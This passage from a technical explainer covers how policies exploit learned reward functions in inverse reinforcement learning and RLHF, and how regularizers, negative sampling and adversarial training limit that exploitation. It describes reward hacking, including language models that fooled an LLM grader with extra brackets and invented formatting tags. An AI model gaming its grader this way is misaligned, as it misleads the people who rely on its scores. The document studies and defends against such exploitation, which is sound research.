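Suppose there are 100 expert pairs and 900 others, and the uncertainty is at most u for 80 of the expert pairs and 720 of the others. Each expert pair starts with a weight of 0.01. The 20 uncertain expert pairs lose their weight, 0.2 in total, which is split equally among the 800 pairs with uncertainty at most u, so each of those gains 0.00025. The expert pairs end up with 82 percent of the weight and the others with 18 percent. If the uncertainty had been at most u for every expert pair, the other data would have had no weight in the reward and would have been used only to train the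 model.

This scheme keeps the policy where the model is reliable, but it doesn't account for how good the behaviour there is. If the 900 other pairs came from a random policy, 18 percent of the upward push on the reward would go to random behaviour.

#### What the guarantee covers

Yue and colleagues bound how far a policy's true average reward per step, J(π), can fall short of the expert's:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}} + 2\,\text{TV}(\hat\rho_\pi, \tilde\rho_E) + 2\,\text{TV}(\tilde\rho_E, \rho_E)$$

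TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The first term is the model's average error over the pairs that the policy visits in the model, measured as the TV distance between true and predicted next states. The second compares those visits with the demonstrations, and the third compares the demonstrations with the expert's true long-run behaviour.

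The bound explains the design, since a policy that stays near the demonstrations and within the reliable part of the model makes the first two terms small. But the bound is weak as a guarantee. True rewards lie between −1 and 1 here, so the gap can never exceed 2. At γ = 0.99, the model error is multiplied by 198, so an average error of 0.0102 is enough to push the bound above 2.

The bound gives no information for simulated robots. The simulator's next state is a single point while the model predicts a Gaussian distribution, so the total variation distance between them is 1 however good the prediction is. Yue and colleagues prove their results for finite state and action spaces, and in practice use the predicted spread as a substitute for the model error. The learned reward does not appear in the bound, so the theorem does not directly guarantee that the reward is accurate at unvisited states.

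#### Results

The experiments used 10,000 recorded pairs per task, either all from an expert or half from an expert and half from a weaker policy. The table compares *CLARE*'s average return with that of the best of five alternatives.

| Task | Half random data: CLARE | Best alternative | All expert data: CLARE | Best alternative | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,874 | 257 | 4,991 | 2,445 | 5,010 |
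| Hopper | 1,892 | 524 | 2,605 | 2,854 | 3,603 |
| Ant | 1,960 | 1,000 | 3,940 | 1,798 | 5,173 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,114 | 124 | 4,975 | 3,751 | 10,749 |

*CLARE* also had the highest score on all four tasks when half the data came from a policy of medium quality. One alternative, which combined ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a model-based algorithm that deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions, never scored above 114. That pessimism did not make up for the flaws in the learned reward, though the scores are so low that bad tuning is hard to rule out.

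It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the negatives. *CLARE* also penalizes the policy for departing from recorded actions, which limits exploitation whatever the learned reward is. Yue and colleagues varied the threshold u and found that lowering it, which moves more weight onto pairs the model predicts confidently, improved performance. But the rollouts serve as negatives even at the highest threshold, so this comparison tests only the weighting. The best u differed between tasks, and someone without a simulator would have no obvious way to choose it.

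Yue and colleagues froze the finished reward and used it to train a new agent in the real simulator, where the agent could explore freely. The agent learned well, and more steadily than one trained on the true reward. This is encouraging, but they didn't run the same test on a reward trained without rollouts.

Freezing such a reward also carries a risk. Once the policy has learned to stop at the dock, its rollouts contain no positions past it, so updates before the freeze can raise the reward there again unnoticed. Keeping old rollouts among the negatives would prevent some of this drift.

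Errors in the dynamics model are harder to fix, because a state that the whole ensemble wrongly predicts to be unreachable never appears in a rollout and so never becomes a negative sample.

### Searching for inputs the network overrates

A policy training against a reward is already a search for overrated states, limited to those it can reach in the environment or the model. The search can also run on the reward network directly. Starting from a recorded input x, *gradient ascent* repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the reward fastest:

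$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon\, \nabla_x r(x)$$

After a fixed number of steps, the inputs the search has found become the negatives in the general loss. Training lowers their reward, and the search starts again on the updated network.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. The task is to design something, such as a protein or a robot's body, using only a fixed set of designs with measured scores. A network that predicts the score usually overrates some unfamiliar designs, and an optimizer finds those designs. They add the general loss to the ordinary regression loss, using designs found by gradient ascent as the negatives. During training, they adjust the weight of the general loss to keep the gap in predicted score between found and recorded designs near a chosen limit. The final search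 for a good design uses the same kind of ascent as training.

In the cart example, suppose the reward is max(0, x) + c·max(0, x − 1), where c starts at 0 and is the only parameter that training changes. Four steps of size 0.5 from the dock take the search to x = 3, where the reward is 3. Lowering c reduces the reward there without affecting the demonstrations. As c falls, the reward increases more slowly past the dock, so the search ends closer to it. Once c is below −1, the reward decreases past the dock, and any search that steps beyond it turns back. Training has then removed the incentive to overshoot using a single moving negative, without needing negatives that cover the track.

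Using fewer negatives matters more in high dimensions, where even a coarse grid needs an impractical number of points, most of which would be wasted on states that the network already scores low. An optimizer exploits the largest overestimates, so a search that resembles the optimizer places negatives where they are most useful.

However, gradient ascent can miss high rewards that a policy would find. Suppose a reward is flat from x = 1 to x = 5 and then rises steeply. Gradient ascent never moves from a starting point on the flat part, because the gradient there is zero, but a policy that explores at random may reach x = 5 and find the rise. In general, the search protects only against optimizers that are no stronger than itself. A reward that shows no failure after 50 steps of ascent may still fail after 5,000, or when the search begins from a different starting point.

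Gradient ascent also has no physical constraints, so it can find a robot with its knee bent backwards or an image that looks like static. Training then uses the network's capacity on inputs that no policy could produce. Restricting the search to action sequences in a dynamics model avoids most of these inputs, but the model's errors carry over to the samples.

Finally, a high reward in an unfamiliar state may be correct. The loss lowers it either way, so a search that is too thorough can leave the network unable to assign higher rewards to states better than those in the data. Trabucco and colleagues have measured scores, which set the correct level for the recorded designs. A reward learned from demonstrations has no such measurements, so choosing the permitted gap is partly guesswork.

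### Adversarial training of language reward models

For language models, the input is text, so a small step along the gradient does not produce a valid input. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead use reinforcement learning to train another language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly but that are unusual and of low quality. They then add these to the reward model's training data as the rejected responses in comparisons. This made the reward model more robust, and policies trained against it exploited it less.

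The hard part is recognizing low-quality responses without asking a person to judge every one. Disagreement between reward models is one signal, since if one model scores a response high and another scores it low, one of them is probably wrong. But reward models trained on similar comparisons tend to share some of their mistakes. If they all overrate long, confident answers, disagreement won't guide the search to long, confident nonsense, and a policy optimized against any of them can still find it.

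## Testing whether a regularizer curbs exploitation

Most experiments so far either kept updating the learned reward while the policy trained or reported only the final policy's true return. Neither kind shows whether a regularizer stops a policy from exploiting a fixed learned reward. Testing this directly requires a task with a known true reward, such as simulated robot control, and a reward learner without access to that true reward.

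### The procedure

1. Train two reward networks on the same demonstrations with the same architecture, one with the regularizer and one without. Tune the learning rate separately for each, because Orsini and colleagues found that the best rate depends on the regularizer.
2. Freeze both networks, along with any running averages that normalize their inputs or outputs. If those averages keep updating, the reward still changes with the policy.
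3. Train new policies from scratch against each frozen reward, with increasing amounts of optimization. Use an ordinary online algorithm in the simulator, so that the policy is free to leave the data.
4. At regular intervals, run the current policy and add up both the learned reward and the true reward over the same episodes.
5. Query both reward networks at states far from the data, including states that neither policy reached.

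The two learned rewards will have different scales, but rescaling every return so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100 makes them comparable. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert is close to optimal, so a policy that scores far above 100 on the learned reward has either outperformed the expert or exploited an error in the reward. This check doesn't need the true reward, so it also works when only demonstrations are available.

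The numbers in this table are invented, to show what a partial success might look like:

| Gradient steps | Learned return, no regularizer | True return, no regularizer | Learned return, gradient penalty | True return, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 38 | 35 | 34 |
| 30,000 | 75 | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 130 | 58 | 88 | 82 |
| 300,000 | 240 | 25 | 115 | 84 |
| 1,000,000 | 410 | 9 | 170 | 51 |

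Without the penalty, the true return peaks at 66 and then collapses while the learned return climbs to four times the expert's. With the penalty, the true return peaks later and higher, at 84, but falls to 51 by the last row. The penalty delays the gap between the two returns but does not prevent it. At 100,000 steps the gap was only 6 points, so stopping the test there would have missed the problem.

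A delay can also come from slower learning, because a regularizer that flattens the reward weakens the training signal, and the policy may then take longer to reach the same bad states. Comparing the runs at equal learned return helps to rule this out. At a learned return of 130, the true return is 58 without the penalty and about 75 with it (interpolated between the last two rows). The comparison is rough because the two learned rewards are different functions, but it suggests that this penalty did more than slow training.

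The number of random seeds also matters because exploitation can be rare. Only one Ant run collapsed in the experiments of Opryshko and colleagues. If a tenth of runs exploit the reward, the chance of seeing none is 59 percent with five seeds and 4 percent with thirty. Plotting each run separately shows collapses that an average could hide.

The results of step 5 should include both the average and the highest reward for states grouped by distance from the nearest demonstration, because training pushes the policy toward the highest reward. Querying the cart's climbing network at x = 2, 5 and 10 would reveal the problem. In higher dimensions, useful test states include recorded failures, samples from the full physical range of the inputs, and states that policies reached by exploiting the unregularized reward. For a negative-sampling method, the test states should come from a different source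 than the negatives.

### Checkpoints chosen by true return

Azad and colleagues trained most of their agents for a million gradient steps. Every 10,000 steps they measured the true return over 25 episodes, and for each seed they kept the checkpoint with the highest average. They then ran that checkpoint for 50 new episodes and reported the result.

The new episodes correct for a checkpoint that was lucky in its first 25 episodes, but not for the choice of when to stop. Applying this rule to the invented table would give true returns of 66 and 84 and hide both declines. It would also make the unregularized reward look usable, although training against it for a million steps would produce a policy scoring 9.

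Choosing a checkpoint this way requires the true return, which someone with only demonstrations doesn't have. A fair test either fixes the number of steps in advance or uses a stopping rule that can be applied in practice, such as stopping when the learned return reaches the expert's level. Reporting both the best and final true returns shows how much the choice of checkpoint matters.

### Pessimistic learners

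Offline reinforcement learning algorithms usually include some pessimism of their own, such as a penalty on the value of actions that the data doesn't contain. This pessimism can make a bad reward look good. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that on many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms produced good policies even when every reward was set to zero or had its sign reversed. The paper attributes this to the combination of pessimism, which gives the policy an incentive to stay within the data, and datasets in which staying there already requires decent behaviour.

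In the cart example, a sufficiently pessimistic learner never drives past the dock, whichever network supplies the reward. The climbing network and the peaked network then lead to the same policy, so the experiment cannot distinguish them.

The main benchmark results that Azad and colleagues report for SR-Reward are hard to interpret because behavioural cloning, which uses no reward, did just as well. On HalfCheetah, one offline algorithm scored 103.8 with the learned reward and 104.7 with the true one, while behavioural cloning scored 104.9. On Ant, the three scores were 82.8, 84.4 and 86.3. When copying the data already gives an expert's score, almost any reward will work if the learner stays close to the data, so these results don't show that the learned reward is nearly as good as the true one. The robot-arm tasks are more informative because copying did much worse there.

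Separating the regularizer's effect from that of pessimism takes at least four sets of runs, in which a pessimistic learner and an ordinary one each optimize the reward with and without its regularizer. If the regularizer helps only the ordinary learner, pessimism was already preventing exploitation in the other runs. A fifth set, in which the pessimistic learner gets a reward of zero everywhere, shows how much of its performance comes from the data alone.

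### When the conservatism is in the value function

*BiCQL-ML*, the offline method that Park proposed, combines reward learning with conservative Q-learning, a standard pessimistic algorithm. It trains a Q-function on the current reward and adds the following penalty at each recorded state:

$$\alpha\left(\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; Q(s, a_{\text{data}})\right)$$

The first term is a smooth version of the highest value of any action, so the penalty pushes down actions that the Q-function rates highly and pushes up the recorded one. The method then updates the reward by regression. At each recorded transition from s to s′, the target for r(s, a) is

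$$Q(s,a) - \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}$$

The two steps alternate until they converge.

All of the reward learning depends on the penalty. If α is zero, fitting the Q-function to the current reward makes Q(s, a) equal to r(s, a) plus the discounted term for the next state. Subtracting that term leaves r(s, a) as the target, which the network already outputs, so the reward stays at its random starting values.

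Suppose α is above zero and the Q-function is stored as a table, with one recorded action per state. Minimizing the penalty plus half the squared error raises Q at the recorded action by α(1 − π), where π = exp Q(s, a)/Σ exp Q(s, a′) is the probability that a softmax policy assigns to that action. The next reward update raises the recorded action's reward by the same amount. With α = 1 and two equally valued actions, each increase is 0.5. The unrecorded action's Q-value falls, but its reward gets no update. If the reward is a neural network, the unrecorded action's reward depends on how the network extrapolates from the recorded actions.

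The Q-function holds the low values for unrecorded actions, so a policy trained on the reward alone loses much of the protection. Park nevertheless evaluated the method this way, fixing the reward and training a new policy on it with Soft Actor-Critic, which has no penalty for leaving the data. With a single expert trajectory, the policies outperformed all the alternatives on three of four simulated robots and did slightly worse than one of the alternatives on the fourth, HalfCheetah.

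This is encouraging for frozen rewards, since the learner was free to explore. However, Park measured only true return and how quickly the policy reached it, so a gap between learned and true return could have grown unnoticed while true return stayed high. The experiments also lack a version without the conservatism. Setting α to zero wouldn't give a useful one, because the reward would stay random. A better comparison would keep α fixed and add a slope constraint or negative samples to the reward itself.

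### Random expert distillation

Some methods fix the reward before policy training starts, so their results bear more directly on exploitation. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, build such a reward from two networks. The *target* network f has random weights that never change. The *predictor* f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output on the expert's state-action pairs. The reward is

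$$r(s,a) = \exp\left(-\sigma\,\|\hat f(s,a) - f(s,a)\|^2\right)$$

This is close to 1 on the demonstrations, where the predictor has learned to match the target, and lower wherever it fails to match.

If both networks use ReLU units, their straight-line extrapolation helps here, because the error normally grows with distance and the reward falls to zero. In the cart example, suppose the networks' slopes differ by 0.5 past the dock. The reward can't exceed 1, and with σ = 1 it is 0.37 at x = 3 and practically zero at x = 10.

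A state outside the data can still receive a reward of 1 if the outputs of the two networks happen to match there. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the networks many outputs, all of which have to match at once. They also point out that a sufficiently powerful optimizer could copy the target perfectly and make the reward 1 everywhere, but this did not happen with their networks in practice.

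The reward's main weakness is on states inside the data, because it measures how familiar a state is rather than how good it is. Every demonstrated position of the cart has a reward of about 1, so parking at x = 0.2 earns as much as parking at the dock. Including the action as an input helps, since the expert was driving at x = 0.2, but only if σ is large enough for the wrong action to lower the reward substantially.

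Blondé and colleagues give a similar reason why their off-policy agents got mediocre results on this reward, merely surviving until the time limit. An agent sufficiently similar to the expert gets almost the same reward at every step, so imitating the expert more closely would add little reward, while falling would lose a lot.

The incentive to stand still can be strong. Suppose standing still earns 0.9 per step, while running like the expert earns 1 but risks a fall that ends the episode. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, standing still has a discounted return of 90. Running has a lower expected return if the chance of a fall exceeds 0.11 percent per step, or about one fall in 890 steps.

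It is unclear whether these agents were exploiting the reward in the strict sense. A curve of the learned return would show whether they had nearly maximized it or failed to optimize it.

The original results were much better. Wang and colleagues used four expert trajectories and an on-policy algorithm, and compared their fixed reward with standard adversarial imitation:

| Task | Fixed reward | Adversarial reward |
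|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,626 ± 4 | 3,614 ± 7 |
| Walker2d | 4,481 ± 21 | 4,878 ± 2,848 |
| Ant | 3,553 ± 349 | 3,187 ± 904 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,072 ± 85 | 4,516 ± 549 |

The fixed reward gave far more consistent results on Walker2d and did clearly worse only on HalfCheetah. A HalfCheetah episode can't end early, so a preference for survival doesn't explain that result. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the policies trained on the fixed reward had to start from behavioural cloning to do well, whereas the adversarial ones could start from random weights. Starting near the expert makes exploitation less likely, because the policy has less opportunity to find errors far from the data.

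The value of σ may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Wang and colleagues choose it so that most expert pairs have a reward close to 1. Blondé and colleagues report that the values in the published code span four orders of magnitude across tasks, so they replaced them with an automatic rule based on the running standard deviation of the prediction error. Differentiating the reward shows that σ also limits its slope, to at most 0.86√σ times the slope of the difference between the two networks. Multiplying σ by 10,000 raises this limit 100-fold. A badly chosen σ can make the reward almost flat or full of narrow peaks.

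In a driving experiment, Wang and colleagues also examined the reward in bad states. They trained policies on a fixed reward learned from a single human demonstration of driving around obstacles, with an extra penalty for ending an episode far from the expert's states. The policies covered an average distance of 4,825 without a collision, compared with 795 for adversarial imitation and 7,485 for the human. The reward was near zero in several collisions and near-collisions absent from the demonstration, as a fixed reward should be. However, the researchers chose these scenes as representative examples, and a search for dangerous states with high rewards would be a harder test.

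Two newer methods avoid the question of exploitation in different ways. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) labels an existing dataset with a similar reward, based on pairs of successive states, and trains a policy offline on the labelled data, so the reward network scores only recorded transitions. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) trains one predictor on the expert's behaviour and another on the agent's, and keeps updating its estimates while the policy learns instead of freezing the reward.

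### A frozen evaluator for advertising bids

The most realistic evidence on frozen rewards comes from a system for buying advertisements. *Enhancing Generative Auto-Bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (Mou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes AIGB-Pearl, which plans how an advertiser on the shopping site Taobao should spread a budget over a day. An *evaluator* network learns from past records to predict the total value a spending plan will bring. The researchers then freeze the evaluator and train a *planner* to produce plans with high predicted value. The evaluator learns from observed results instead of demonstrations, so its task is easier than inverse reinforcement learning.

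#### Why the true value has a bounded slope

A limit on the slope of the true reward is usually an assumption, but Mou and colleagues can prove one here. Suppose the day is divided into T intervals and R is the highest ratio of value to price among the available ads. Extra spending in one interval then adds at most R times that amount in value. Summing this bound over the intervals shows that the total value has a Lipschitz constant of at most √T·R with respect to the Euclidean distance between spending plans.

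For example, with T = 4 and R = 3 the limit is 6. Spending an extra 0.1 of the budget in every interval moves the plan a distance of √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2 and adds at most 4 × 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 in value, which is 6 times the distance.

The proof compares two plans that face the same auctions. On different days, the same spending can bring different value, so no finite slope can bound the difference in value by the difference in spending.

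Let K be this limit, and let the evaluator's slope be at most kK. If the evaluator's average error on the recorded plans is at most δ, then its predicted value L for the planner and the true value J satisfy

$$|J - L| \;\le\; \delta + (1 + k)\,K\,W$$

where W is the Kantorovich distance between the planner's plans and the recorded ones. This is the earlier error limit of (k + k*)·d, averaged over plans. Smoothness only sets how fast the possible error grows with W, so the guarantee is useful only if something keeps W small.

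AIGB-Pearl therefore constrains the planner as well. One loss term, which the paper calls the KL constraint, trains the planner to imitate recorded plans. Another limits how much its output changes when someone asks for a better result than any in the data. With the chosen limit of 0.5, raising the requested value by 0.1 should move the distribution of plans by at most 0.05.

#### What the tests measured

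Mou and colleagues constrain the evaluator by penalizing pairs of plans whose predicted values differ by more than the slope limit allows. After training, they measured slopes on 8,000 sampled pairs and estimated the evaluator's Lipschitz constant at 2.2, compared with 1.62 for the true value in their data. They consider the constraint satisfied, but 2.2 is 36 percent above the true value's constant, and the evaluator's actual constant could be higher still because a sample of pairs gives only a lower bound.

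They then ran live comparisons on Taobao:

| Comparison | Advertisers | Days | Change in sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGB-Pearl against an earlier planner without an evaluator | 6,000 | 19 | +3.0% |
| The same, for advertisers absent from the training data | 4,000 | 19 | +3.2% |
| With the planner's imitation term against without it | 6,000 | 8 | +1.1% |
| With the planner's slope limit against without it | 6,000 | 8 | +1.8% |

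A frozen evaluator can evidently guide a planner to better results in a real market. However, the last two rows concern constraints on the planner, not the evaluator's own slope penalty, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from a smoother reward. The imitation term's 1.1 percent gain also came with a 1.0 percent increase in spending, so the value per unit spent hardly changed.

Three example plans are the clearest sign of exploitation. When the researchers removed both of its constraints, the planner produced plans that overspent, left much of the budget unused or had cumulative spending that fell over time. The live results include sales and costs but not the evaluator's predictions, so they don't show how far predicted value diverged from true value.

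The evaluator's accuracy on held-out data doesn't settle this either. On the real-world data, it scored 77.4 percent at ranking pairs of plans from the training data and 75.1 percent on held-out plans, where guessing would score 50 percent. The held-out plans came from the same set of records as the training plans, split by cross-validation, though Mou and colleagues call them out-of-distribution. A planner that maximizes the evaluator's score can produce plans unlike any in those records.

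### Regularizing the policy's parameters instead

Language models provide some of the clearest plots of learned against true performance. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made such plots to test a method that is easy to confuse with a gradient penalty on the reward. It leaves the reward unchanged. With φ for the policy's parameters and J for its expected learned reward, training maximizes

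$$J(\phi) - \lambda\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

This gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters, whereas a gradient penalty on the reward uses the gradient with respect to the reward network's input. The extra term favours *flat optima*, where small changes to the policy barely change its reward. To compute the term, the algorithm takes the policy gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and takes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters to reduce the norm.

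The argument for this method still assumes that the true reward is smooth. If similar responses deserve similar rewards, a learned reward that changes sharply between two of them must be wrong about at least one. A policy at a steep peak produces many such pairs, so avoiding steep peaks should keep the policy where the learned reward is more accurate. The proof assumes continuous actions and a policy with Gaussian noise. Language models satisfy neither assumption, and it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two texts.

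In the most direct experiment, small models learned to solve school mathematics problems while another language model, which had the correct answers, scored their work from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The models had learned to fool the grader with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

The table shows true accuracy on these problems and the win rate against reference answers in a second experiment with a learned reward model. The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

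| Test | Before training | No regularizer | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Following instructions, 1.5 billion parameters | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Following instructions, 3 billion parameters | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

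Gradient regularization did best in every row. The mathematics results are the stronger evidence, because checking an answer gives a true score that doesn't depend on another model. In the instruction tests, the researchers stopped each run early according to its win rate on the training prompts, which can hide a later decline. The same commercial model both supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the final answers.

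For a third task, summarizing online posts, Ackermann and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. It labelled the training data for the smaller reward model and later served as the true reward, so they could measure the smaller model's accuracy on the current policy's summaries. The smaller model's error fell as the gradient norm fell, which supports their explanation. The same setup could test a smoothed language reward model, although the results would apply to people only as far as the larger model's outputs match human judgement.

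Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour a reward that is flat but wrong, and that a low gradient norm would then be misleading. The cart example shows how this could happen. With a cap of 5 on the climbing network, a cart parked at x = 10 already gets the maximum reward, and small changes to its policy don't change that reward. The penalty is therefore zero, and gradient regularization does nothing to move the cart back.
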